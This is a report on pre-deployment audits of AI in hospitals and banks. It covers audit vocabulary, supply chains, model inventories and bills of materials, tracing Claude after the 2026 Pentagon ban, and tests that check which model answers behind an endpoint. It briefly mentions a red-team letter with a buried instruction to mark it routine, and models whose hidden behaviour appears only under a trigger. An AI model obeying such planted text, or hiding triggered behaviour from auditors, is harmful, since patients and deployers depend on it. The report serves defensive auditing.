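# Pre-deployment audits of AI systems in critical infrastructure such as finance and healthcare: what an audit can verify

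## What a pre-deployment audit is and who takes part in it

In a pre-deployment audit, an auditor compares evidence about an AI system with stated criteria and reports a finding before an organisation starts to rely on the system. Banks, hospitals and other essential services hire outside auditors or use their own staff when deciding whether to let software influence loans, diagnoses or other decisions that people depend on. The software may contain a statistical model that scores credit applications or, increasingly, a large language model, which is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language. The organisation usually buys the language model as part of another company's product.

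AI auditors have not had the decades that auditors of accounts, factories and aircraft have had to settle their methods. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents for audits that look at how an AI system fits with its parts and surroundings, and kept 58. Nearly two-thirds of those proposed an auditing method rather than applying an existing one. About a third dealt with healthcare and only 5.2% with finance.

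### Claim, criterion, evidence, finding

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO defines criteria as the requirements that an auditor compares evidence against, and audit evidence as records, statements of fact or other information that are relevant to the criteria and verifiable. A finding is the result of comparing the evidence with the criteria. ISO wrote the guidelines for management systems, which are the policies and processes an organisation uses to run itself, but allows other uses if the auditors have the right competence.

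An audit of a product also needs a claim, a statement about the system specific enough for evidence to support or refute it. Suppose a hospital is considering buying a tool that reads referral letters from family doctors and flags the urgent ones. The vendor claims that the tool flags 97 of every 100 urgent letters. The hospital sets a criterion of at least 95 in 100, and counts a letter as urgent when two of its consultants independently say so. For evidence, the auditor runs the tool on 400 of last year's urgent letters, and it flags 368 of them, or 92 in 100. The finding is that the tool does not meet the criterion. A tool can also meet the criterion without meeting the claim, as this one would have if it had flagged 96 in 100.

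The test on 400 letters is only part of the audit. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies on auditing whether AI systems keep working when conditions change. It says that a test produces observations under particular conditions, while an audit must judge whether the evidence is adequate for the claim and state the limits of that judgement. In the paper's example, an image classifier stays accurate when a tester adds visual noise, but that result does not establish how it copes with blur or fog. The hospital's auditor would want to know whether the 400 letters included scanned and handwritten ones, and whether they all came from one clinic.

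### Neighbouring terms

Buyers and sellers of these services often use "audit", "evaluation" and "red teaming" interchangeably. The speaker in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk on the research organisation FAR.AI's website, warned that this confusion leads to checkbox exercises and false confidence, because a company can point to whichever activity it has done. The table applies each term to the referral tool.

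| Activity | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Measures some property of a model or system, with or without a pass mark | The model's developer counts how many medical exam questions it answers correctly |
| Validation | Checks that a model performs well enough for a particular use, on data suited to that use | The hospital runs the tool on its own past letters |
| Red teaming | Looks for ways to make the system fail | A tester writes a letter with a buried instruction to treat it as routine |
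| Certification | Gives an independent body's written statement that the product meets specified requirements | A certification body confirms that the tool meets a published software standard |
| Continuous monitoring | Watches for changes that could undo an earlier conclusion | Software tracks the weekly share of flagged letters and alerts staff when it shifts |
| Audit | Judges whether the evidence supports a claim, against stated criteria | An auditor weighs the validation results and the red team's report and issues a finding |

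The term "validation" causes the most trouble in practice, because banks and standards bodies each have an established meaning for it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) separates validation, which confirms that a claim is plausible for an intended future use, from verification, which confirms that a claim about results already obtained is true. For American banks, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which excludes generative AI, describes validation as evaluating whether a model performs as expected, generally before its first use. Under that guidance, internal audit examines whether the bank's model risk practices are rigorous and effective, but does not repeat the validation. A bank that says its "audit" covered a model may therefore mean that its auditors checked the validators' work without testing the model themselves.

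Assurance is the broadest of these terms. NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* (2024), from a US government agency, defines it as the product of practices that can give justified confidence that a system works in context as its makers claim, and treats an audit as one tool for achieving it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two more sharply. It describes an audit as looking at outcomes, mostly after deployment and often in a punitive spirit, while assurance also covers how the system is built and continues throughout its life. ISO's definition doesn't limit audits to the period after deployment, but the paper's point about timing is useful as a description of usual practice. Before deployment, an auditor has no record of how the system has behaved in the hospital or bank that will use it. The substitutes are past cases, invented cases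 and shadow mode, in which the system runs on live cases while staff withhold its output from the people who make the decisions.

### From developer to deployer

Three organisations are involved in the referral tool. A developer trained the language model. A vendor chose that model, wrote its instructions for judging letters, built the software around it and sold the result. The hospital, as the deployer, connects the tool to its patient records and decides which member of staff looks at the letters the tool did not flag, and how soon. A lending product involves the same three roles, with a bank in place of the hospital and credit files in place of letters. The names for these roles vary between documents. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call the vendor the "deployer" and the bank or hospital the "user", so a contract should define both terms.

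Each party knows something the others don't. In Reed and colleagues' account of the chain, developers know their models' limitations and failure modes but not how customers will use them. Vendors adapt the model for the setting where harm would occur, and are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. Deployers understand the use best, including details such as which clinic always sends its letters late on a Friday, but may not know about weaknesses that developers or vendors have found.

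Vendors cannot always supply the missing information. In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of how vendors of public-sector AI report on their own products, vendors who build on other companies' models said they could not disclose training data or model internals because they had never had access to them. Large customers face the same problem. *Unmitigated?* (2026), which examines how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes Citigroup's complaint that developers' secrecy "forces users of generative AI to blindly trust their claims". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists intellectual property, competitive advantage and model security among developers' legitimate reasons for withholding information.

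When a high-risk product contains a general-purpose model, the EU's AI Act requires the model's developer and the product's vendor to share some information. According to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), the developer publishes a summary and gives the vendor specific information about the model, and the vendor gives the deployer the software with instructions for use. Sharing anything more depends on written agreements. The deployer must be able to explain a decision to the person it affects, but is the furthest removed from the model of the three.

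Fuller disclosure would still miss some risks. Reed and colleagues point out that a company may not know it has created a risk, and that some risks arise only where one company's technology meets another's. The vendor's software might cut long letters to a fixed length, and the hospital's scanner might add a cover sheet to each one. The last paragraph, where the family doctor mentions the lump, would then never reach the model, even though each component did what its maker intended. Owotogbe and colleagues presented 128 practitioners with 43 requirements drawn from the literature, and the practitioners added only one, which concerned external components and supply-chain dependencies.

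*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model on which the company builds. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI developers, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the argument holds. A hospital, for example, cannot inspect the developer's training process and must take it on trust. It can still learn a good deal by testing an AI tool on its own letters, as long as the auditor states what they had to assume.

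### Kinds of auditor and kinds of access

ISO sorts audits by who conducts them and for whom. In an internal, or first-party, audit, an organisation audits itself. In a second-party audit, the auditor is somebody with an interest in the organisation, usually a customer. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an independent body, such as a certification company or a public authority.

An audit by an outside firm is not necessarily independent. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a consultant who works on behalf of the vendor and under its control performs a first-party activity, and one who does the same for the purchaser performs a second-party activity. Kim and colleagues use "third-party" more loosely, for anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. The same report could therefore be called "third-party" under one definition and "first-party" under the other, so readers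 also need to know who paid for it, who chose the tests and who could have stopped publication.

The more independent auditors are, the less access they tend to have. An internal auditor can easily ask for the data but works for the organisation that wants the product launched. Kim and colleagues note this conflict of interest, and also that outside auditors may never see critical information. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that auditors describe the same difficulty: companies withhold information because it is commercially confidential, because they put delivery first, or because they do not know what risks their systems pose. An audit by a customer, such as a hospital, falls between an internal and an outside audit. The hospital has a strong reason to find faults before it signs the contract, which is also when it has the most leverage over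 what the vendor will show.

Auditors can have different degrees of access to a model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights (the numerical values set by training) and its internal activity while it processes an input. Brundage and colleagues describe black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. They use "gray-box" for partial access, such as to the scores from which the model computes the probability of each possible next word. Owotogbe and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documentation, data and the developer's own test results. Authors draw the boundaries differently (Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access), so an agreement that promises "white-box access" is of little use unless it lists what the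 auditor can inspect.

An auditor of the referral tool often has less than black-box access to the model. The vendor's software rewrites the hospital's inputs before they reach the model, and the model's answers come back through the same software.

### What makes a system critical

A system is critical when other people or services depend on it and its failure either spreads or causes irreversible harm. The referral tool is critical because a patient whose letter waits six weeks in the routine pile cannot recover that time. A lending model may be critical because its errors can spread. A single wrongful refusal can be corrected, but if many lenders rely on the same model, an applicant it misjudges faces the same error at each of them. The Federal Reserve asks each bank to consider this kind of risk in aggregate across its own models, where they feed into one another or share data and assumptions.

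Companies that deploy AI systems also depend on their model suppliers. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to Anthropic's Claude model without warning, which disrupted service for more than 60 accounts. The company's only recourse was an online form. Testing the model's accuracy would not have revealed this risk.

An organisation can release most office software, watch what goes wrong and repair it, but in a critical service the people who discover the fault are patients or borrowers. Davis and colleagues open their review with the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. According to the incident analyses they cite, Boeing had updated and deployed the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked training in how to counter its errors. Software that acts by itself leaves even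 less time for correction, since a payment sent by an AI agent may be impossible to recover by the time a supervisor reads the log. Reed and colleagues conclude that retrospective oversight no longer works for managing such risk.

Aviation auditors require evidence from the same level as the fault, so a fault of the whole system requires a test of the whole system. In a hospital, that system exists only once the AI tool is connected to the hospital's records and staff, which limits what earlier testing can verify. AI evaluators have mostly worked at other levels. Davis and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model, and 3% the full system. A pre-deployment audit therefore needs at least a realistic trial installation. It should also be dated, because Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or its surrounding software can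 make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

### Three questions for the auditor

The work divides into three questions that call for different evidence.

The auditor first has to establish whether a product contains an AI model and which one, because test results for one model are weak evidence about a replacement. The hospital knows that the referral tool it is buying uses AI, but it may not know that last spring's update to its records software added a model that summarises the notes. Even where the vendor names a model, the auditor has to check that the name is correct.

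Auditors use the 400 letters to test whether the system does what its maker claims. The claim is in writing, and the hard part is choosing enough fair cases and a sound way to decide what the right answer was in each.

The third question is whether the system does anything that nobody has disclosed. During training, a model can acquire a behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, or trigger, and does not show up in ordinary testing. Under NTIA's glossary, an audit may be limited to verifying claims, or it may examine a system's trustworthiness regardless of what its maker has claimed. The hospital can copy the claim for the second question from the vendor's brochure, but for the third it has to write a negative claim itself, that the tool does nothing of consequence beyond what its makers have disclosed.

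## Finding out whether an AI model is inside a critical system

The hospital buying the referral tool may already run several AI models without knowing it. For example, an update to its records software may have added one that summarises notes. To find these models, an auditor builds or checks an AI inventory, a register of the AI systems an organisation uses that records the purpose, owner, supplier and model of each. Many organisations compile the inventory by asking heads of department what AI they use, as banks do for their model inventories, so it lists only the systems those people know about.

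It helps to decide early what counts as one entry. One model in one product for one purpose is a workable unit, because the same model might both summarise notes and draft discharge letters, and mistakes in those two tasks would harm patients differently.

### From critical functions to vendors

In a hospital, the auditor starts with the functions that cannot stop, such as admitting emergencies, dispensing medicines, reporting blood tests and sorting referrals. For each one, the auditor follows a real case from start to finish, sits with the staff who handle it and records every piece of software involved. A referral letter might pass through the scanner's text recognition, the records system, the booking system and a chatbot that a clerk uses on their phone to help with long letters. A list from the IT department would probably leave out the chatbot. Tracing a function finds systems, but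 not always the models inside them, and it can miss systems further upstream. For example, if the laboratory's software reorders its queue by predicted urgency, a doctor waiting for a result cannot tell that the software delayed it.

The auditor then reads the contracts, invoices and purchase records for each system. The data protection annex is often more useful than the product description, because it names the companies that receive personal data from the vendor, which may include a model developer. Cloud bills often itemise the use of models, and expense claims can reveal a subscription that one department took out on its own. Purchase records miss models that were free or were added after the purchase. If the hospital signed for its records software in 2021 and the vendor added the summarising model later, the hospital has no contract or invoice for the model. The vendor's release notes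 may mention it, if the hospital kept them.

Where the records leave a gap, the auditor asks the vendor in writing whether any part of the product, or any service it calls, uses a trained model to produce text, scores, rankings or predictions. This is better than asking "Do you use AI?", because a vendor can call such a feature analytics or automation and answer no. The auditor also asks who developed the model, whose servers it runs on, which features are installed but switched off, and whether the vendor has asked its own suppliers the same questions.

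A vendor's answers are often the only practical evidence of a model that runs on the vendor's servers. They are wrong when the vendor doesn't know, prefers not to tell, or describes the version it sold instead of the version now running. A contract can deal with the last problem by requiring the vendor to give notice before an update adds, replaces or switches on a model.

### The bill of materials

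Vendors can also answer in a standard form, the software bill of materials (SBOM), which is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Security teams use it to check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which extends the list to AI and sorts the information into seven clusters. The cybersecurity agencies of the seven G7 countries issued it with the European Commission.

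| Cluster | What it covers | Use in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | The list itself: its author, date, version and signature | Shows whether the list is older than the last update |
| System-level properties | The product's components, version, data flows and intended use | Names outside services that receive data |
| Models | Each model's name, version, producer, lineage, training and licence | Identifies the model, and any earlier model it was built from |
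| Datasets | The origin, content, sensitivity and licence of the data | Shows whether anyone trained a model on patient records |
| Infrastructure | The software and hardware that the system needs to run | Points to libraries that run models |
| Security properties | Controls, certifications and known vulnerabilities | Shows whether the vendor protects against planted instructions |
| Key performance indicators | Security measurements and figures such as uptime and delay | Gives the vendor's claims about reliability |

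The working group states that the elements create no requirements, although laws in some countries may require some of the same information. A hospital that wants the list has to ask for it in the contract.

The models cluster includes an entry for a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's file. Any change to the file changes the hash. If the model is stored on the hospital's own server, the auditor can confirm which model it is by computing the hash and comparing it with the one on the vendor's list. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the vendor has no file to compute a hash from, and the working group tells it to enter "unknown". The best evidence is therefore missing for closed models, which the auditor has the fewest other ways to check. For these, the auditor has only a name and version number that the vendor copied from the developer, and can test them only indirectly,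 by inferring the model from the system's answers.

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with 17 partner organisations, covers component lists for all kinds of software. CISA asks whoever writes a list to mark whether a missing entry is unknown to them or withheld, so the auditor can follow up. It also recommends a digital signature, which confirms who issued the list and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the list is complete. CISA suggests using tools that analyse the finished program to look for components missing from the list.

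Under CISA's guidance, a customer should be able to conclude that a flaw in a component does not affect them if the component is not listed. An auditor should be slower to conclude that an unlisted model is absent, because the same guidance allows authors to leave out files that are not code, and a vendor could argue that a file of model weights is data. A list may also be out of date. CISA wants a new one with every update, but acknowledges that cloud software changes so often that the lists could overwhelm both the producer and the operator.

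The auditor therefore treats the vendor's list as a claim to be tested. For example, the auditor can scan a few systems without consulting their lists, then compare the results with the lists. If the scan finds a model that a list omits, the vendor's other lists are also in doubt.

### Looking at the traffic and the machines

Most traffic from the hospital to the internet leaves through a gateway, which can record which computer contacted which address, when, and how much data it sent. The auditor compares that log with a list of known model endpoints, the addresses where developers and cloud companies answer model requests. Encryption hides a request's content but usually not the destination's name. If the records server contacts such an endpoint every time a nurse opens a patient's file, the software almost certainly has an embedded model.

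Using a log takes little work if the hospital already keeps one, but the log covers only the period kept. A log of a few weeks can miss a model that helps to compile a quarterly return. The log also misses the clerk's phone if it is on a mobile network, and any model stored on the hospital's own machines, which needs no outside connection. The largest gap is software that the vendor hosts, because the log shows only an ordinary connection to the vendor and not the call that the vendor's server makes to the model.

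The auditor scans servers and code to find models stored locally. Weights are usually stored in large files with recognisable formats, and the programs that run them depend on a fairly small set of well-known libraries. A search of the code can also find the address of a model's endpoint, or the key used to call it, before the software has made any calls, so scanning is the best way to find a feature that is installed but switched off. Scanning produces false alarms, because a developer may have left an unused library behind, and it misses encrypted files and sealed equipment that the hospital has no right to open. An older scoring model may be just a column of numbers in a database, which a search for large files would miss.

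The auditor can confirm a suspected dependency on a model by removing the model. On a staging copy, a duplicate of the system that isn't used for real patients, a technician blocks the model's endpoint or removes its file, runs a normal day's work and compares the results with those from before. The summary box in the patient record should go blank. The referral tool might also unexpectedly flag fewer letters, because it had been using those summaries as well as the letters and nobody had documented it.

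Blocking calls to a suspected model in a staging copy of the system is the most expensive method, and the result is easy to misread when no errors appear. Some software switches to a second model when the first doesn't answer, so there is no error and the output changes only slightly. The technician should therefore compare the outputs as well as count the errors, and check the log for calls to a new address. The staging copy may also lack some of the live system's connections.

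The table sets the six methods against three kinds of model that auditors often miss.

| Method | Model called from the vendor's own servers | Model stored on the hospital's servers | Feature switched on by an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing functions | If staff recognise its output | If staff recognise its output | If staff noticed the change |
| Contracts and purchases | Often, through the list of companies that receive data | Sometimes, through licence terms | Rarely |
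| Vendor disclosure | Yes, if the vendor knows and answers fully | Yes, if the vendor knows and answers fully | Only if the answer is newer than the update |
| Gateway logs | No | No | Yes, if it calls out through the gateway |
| Scanning servers and code | No | Usually, unless the file is encrypted or sealed | Often, even before anyone switches it on, if the code is on the hospital's servers |
| Disconnection in a staging copy | Only by cutting off the vendor's whole service | Yes | Only if the copy has the update |

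### The order to remove Claude

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, had to trace Anthropic's Claude models through its own systems and those of its contractors. The department had used Claude since 2024. It wanted Claude to be available for all lawful uses, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

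On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth determined that Claude's presence in his department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. According to the National Law Review, the department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them on department work.

Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, describes what the procurement rules required. A contractor whose supply chain an order might affect must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it supplied the banned product to the government or used it while performing the contract. If it did, it must report this within three business days and report a plan for dealing with it within ten. The same clause binds every subcontractor and covers software and services in which the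 banned technology is only embedded or incidental. Mayer Brown advised contractors to inventory their use of Claude at once. A contractor that starts its inventory only when it has to answer is unlikely to have a reliable answer in three days.

Anthropic could not have supplied the list. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists as undisputed that the department reached its version of Claude through partner companies' platforms, and that Anthropic has no direct view of how the department uses it. The court also found that contractors sold products to the government that integrated Claude, or that they had created with Anthropic's technology "to various degrees". Products in the second group are hard to find by any search, because code that Claude helped to write keeps running after the contractor cancels its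 subscription, and neither a gateway log nor a scan for model files would show where the code came from.

An inventory therefore depends on how "use" is defined, and contractors had no clear definition. The National Law Review asks whether the ban covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports a defence contract, or a third-party program used by a contractor's whole workforce. It expects some contractors to drop Anthropic's products entirely to avoid the question. Contractors also received requests, in varying forms, to certify that they did not use Claude. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that they had no duty to certify or remove anything without written direction from a contracting officer. If a contractor reported nothing, it might be only because nobody had asked.

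Accounts conflict on when the department finished removing Anthropic's products. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, as saying in September that about 90% of the work had moved to other models. He added that everything in Maven, the intelligence platform Palantir runs for the department, had moved "months ago". On 5 October the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a reprinted BBC report, cites several people who said that Claude was still in use the week before and was embedded in Maven. A week later, Palantir's technology chief said that the department had already replaced Anthropic's AI without any effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar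 says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

Michael later gave a narrower answer, in a 20 November interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). When the interviewer asked whether the department was using Claude at all, he replied, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", and said it was not using Claude for the purposes Anthropic refuses.

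The officials and Palantir had reason to report success, and many of the BBC's sources were anonymous, so we can't tell from the public statements when Maven stopped using Claude. Some of the disagreement may be over what "moved" means, since a platform can have a new default model while some of its users still call the old one. Maven's own records of calls to Claude, over a month or more, would be much better evidence. Supporting a figure of 90% also requires a reliable count of all the uses, which is the hardest thing to get from this kind of search.

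Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that Claude sat "on top" of existing software and appeared only in certain places. She told the BBC that it would still have been hard to remove from Maven quickly because it was deeply integrated. Both can be true, since a model can be a separate component that is quick to disconnect even when people rely on its output for their work.

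Courts have disagreed about whether the order was lawful. On 27 August the California court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and set aside a designation under a statute that concerns sabotage by an "adversary". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, under a statute that covers manipulation of a product by "any person". The department argues that a supplier that can build restrictions into a model could stop it from doing necessary work. The majority accepted this without finding bad intent. It said the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

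Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the majority extended a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to every government contractor. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The ban on using Claude in the department's contracts still stands, so contractors still have to be able to find Claude in their systems.

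### When the model has no supplier to ask

Someone searching for Claude can look for calls to Anthropic or to a company that resells access. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may produce no such calls. A vendor can download the model once, train it further, rename it and run it on its own servers. The original developer may not know that the product exists.

A hospital whose booking software runs on a model adapted from an earlier one would see only the vendor's brand. The G7 working group's entry for a model's lineage is meant to identify the earlier model, but the vendor fills it in. If the software runs on the hospital's machines, the auditor can also check the configuration files stored with the weights, which often still name the original architecture. When the vendor hosts the software, the auditor has only the vendor's statements and what can be inferred from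 the model's answers.

### Estimating what the search missed

Any search will miss some uses of AI, but an auditor can get some idea of how many by comparing two separate searches. Suppose the hospital's gateway logs show 60 uses, vendors disclose 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The auditor then knows of 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 uses.

The overlap allows an estimate of the total. Of the 60 uses in the logs, vendors disclosed 30, or half. If vendors disclosed half of all the uses in the hospital, their 50 disclosures are half of the total, which must be 100:

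60 × 50 / 30 = 100

About 20 uses are therefore missing from both lists. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to count fish by marking one catch, releasing it and checking what share of the next catch is marked. With numbers this small, chance alone creates a wide margin of error. After a standard correction, the estimated total is 99, with a 95% range of roughly 84 to 115.

The method assumes that the two lists are independent, which here means that vendors are as likely to disclose a use that the gateway missed as one that it recorded. The gateway can miss whole classes of model without biasing the estimate if vendors disclose those classes at the same rate as the rest, but they may not. Vendors disclosed 20 uses that are absent from the logs, and the total depends on what share of all unlogged uses those 20 represent.

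| Share of uses outside the logs that vendors disclose | Uses outside the logs | Total uses | Missing from both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half, as for uses in the logs | 40 | 100 | 20 |
| One fifth | 100 | 160 | 80 |
| Four fifths | 25 | 85 | 5 |

The estimate is too low when both methods easily find the same uses. For example, both lists will probably include a large vendor's clearly labelled assistant and miss a small supplier's undocumented local model. The lists then overlap more than they would if the searches were independent, which makes the search look more thorough than it was.

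The estimate is too high when each method finds what the other misses. For example, the logs show staff using a chatbot in a browser, but no vendor discloses that use. Conversely, a vendor may advertise AI features in a hosted product that never appear in the logs. The auditor can reduce this error by leaving out staff chatbots and estimating purchased products separately. For embedded models, an estimate that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, and also more likely, because poorly documented models tend to be harder to detect.

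The estimate also depends on how carefully the auditor matches the lists. A log records a machine and an address, while a disclosure lists a product and a model, so the auditor has to judge which pairs describe the same use. If five more pairs turn out to match, the overlap rises from 30 to 35 and the estimate falls from 100 to 86.

The auditor can rely less on either list by picking ten systems at random from the critical functions and searching each by every available method, including disconnection. Suppose this turns up 12 uses, eight of which were already in the inventory. If the inventory holds two-thirds of the uses everywhere, its 80 entries are part of a total of 120, and 40 are missing from it. Twelve is a small sample, but the hospital would be wise to plan for the larger number until it has searched more of its systems.

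## Checking which model answers behind a vendor's interface

Suppose the vendor of the referral tool lists its model as Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, but doesn't run the model itself. Its software sends each letter, along with the model's name, to a hosting company's endpoint and gets text back. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) points out that nothing in this exchange proves that the named model wrote the answer. The host can pass the letter to any model, and it saves money by using a smaller one or a quantised one, which stores each weight with less precision and so costs less to run. The vendor's list of components may then be wrong without the vendor knowing.

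Such substitutions do happen. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial resellers of well-known models. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 46% of the 24 endpoints checked in that study failed an identity test, and that one service sold as GPT-5 was really GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

An auditor can use three kinds of test to check which model is answering. An equality test checks whether the endpoint answers just as the claimed model does. An identification test finds which of a set of known models the endpoint most resembles. A lineage test checks for signs that someone made the model by retraining, compressing or merging another one. These tests can give different results. For example, a heavily quantised Maverick may fail an equality test but still be identified as Maverick.

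For any of these, the auditor has to bypass the vendor's software and reach the model directly. The referral tool accepts only letters, so the auditor either asks for a key to the endpoint and account that the product uses or watches a technician send the questions there.

### Forty one-word answers

In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) identifies models from their answers to requests such as "Name a smell. Reply with one word only." Models give many of the same answers, but each also tends to repeat some distinctive ones. For example, one model may consistently answer "petrichor" where most answer "lavender."

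Parikh first built a profile of each of 94 models by asking 96 such questions eight times and counting the answers. To identify an endpoint, the auditor asks it some of the same questions and estimates how likely each of the 94 models was to give the answers that came back. For a single answer, the estimated probability is

(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)

Here n is how often the model gave that answer in its profile, and N is how many answers to that question the profile holds. V is the number of different answers that all the models gave to the question, plus one. The added 0.1 prevents a score of zero, which would rule a model out because of one unusual word. The auditor multiplies the probabilities together and picks the model with the highest result. (Parikh adds logarithms instead, which gives the same ranking.)

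The table gives a worked example with three questions and invented counts. Each profile has eight answers per question and V is 20, so the denominator is always 8 + 2 = 10.

| The endpoint's answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell: petrichor | 6 of 8, so 0.61 | 1 of 8, so 0.11 | 0 of 8, so 0.01 |
| Bird: heron | 5 of 8, so 0.51 | 7 of 8, so 0.71 | 8 of 8, so 0.81 |
| Poet: Rumi | 2 of 8, so 0.21 | 6 of 8, so 0.61 | 8 of 8, so 0.81 |
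| Product | 0.065 | 0.048 | 0.007 |

Model C always names the same bird and poet as the endpoint, but it ranks last because it never gave the answer "petrichor". Model A ranks first, but its score is only 1.4 times Model B's, which is too small a difference to show which of them is behind the endpoint. If every further three answers favoured A by the same factor, A's score would be about 60 times B's after 39 answers.

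Parikh's method identified the exact model 92.5% of the time from one answer to each of 40 questions, compared with 1.1% for guessing. Accuracy was 54.5% with ten answers and 98.4% with 96. Parikh scored each answer against a profile built only from other answers. In a separate trial on another host, with the names hidden until scoring was finished, the method identified all ten models.

Identification is harder when the host or vendor adds a system prompt (text placed before the user's message). Parikh asked 14 models 31 questions, twice each. Accuracy was 98% with no system prompt, 89% with "You are a helpful assistant" and 86% with a prompt that gave the model a persona called Ava. Across tests with different numbers of questions, system prompts lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 points. With four answers to each question instead of two, accuracy rose to 94% with the "helpful assistant" prompt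 and 91% with the Ava prompt.

### One confirmed substitution in 96 endpoints

Parikh then tested 96 endpoints of 13 open-weight models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosting companies. Of these, 92 matched the advertised model, and the whole audit cost $7.20.

One endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick gave answers resembling those of Google's Gemma 4 31B, while Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates. When Parikh asked the endpoint its name, it answered "Gemma 4" in two of three replies. The bills were stronger evidence, because hosts charge by the token (a word or piece of a word) and different model families split text into tokens differently. For three test messages, the endpoint billed 20, 43 and 24 tokens. Hosts offering Gemma 4 bill exactly the same counts, while Maverick's are 15, 40 and 21. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official release but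 did not address the token counts. By 20 October, the endpoint had disappeared from OpenRouter.

Parikh did not confirm a substitution at the other three. An endpoint for Kimi K2.5 answered like the older Kimi K2, but so did other K2.5 endpoints once Parikh turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning, so the likely cause is a setting. Mistral's own endpoint for Mistral Small 3.2 came closest to a newer Mistral model in two of three runs. A DeepSeek endpoint resembled different models on different days. Parikh left the Mistral and DeepSeek cases unresolved. An auditor with a result like these should report the model as unconfirmed and ask the host for its configuration.

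### Comparing an endpoint with a trusted copy

An equality test compares the vendor's interface with a trusted copy of the claimed model, which can be weights that the auditor runs or the developer's own endpoint. The auditor sends the same prompts to both and checks whether their answers differ by more than chance would explain.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test of whether two sources serve the same model. Each source is asked to continue passages from Wikipedia, and the test compares the continuations position by position. If answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source do, the models probably differ. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected quantised and watermarked versions with a median success rate of 77.4%. In summer 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints, at a cost of under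 $1 per endpoint.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends 100 prompts to the endpoint once each. For every prompt, a local copy of the model the vendor claims to serve writes 100 answers, and the auditor ranks the endpoint's answer among them by how predictable its words are to the local copy. If the models are the same, the endpoint's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The test works only for open-weight models, because the auditor has to run a copy. It also rarely detected models quantised to 8 bits, a mild form of quantisation.

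A model's answers to factual questions can also help identify it. Most models know the famous facts, and on very obscure ones a model's guess changes each time. On some facts in between, a model keeps giving the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, that other models don't share. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects questions about such facts for the claimed model, then compares how often the endpoint's answers differ from the stored ones with how often the genuine model's do. Across 16 commercial models, KBF caught all 155 substitutions by a model that was cheaper or in the same price band, with no false alarms in 16 trials without a substitution. Auditing the most expensive model tested cost $0.67 per audit, after a one-off cost for finding the questions. On six reseller platforms, KBF flagged 7 of 28 endpoints.

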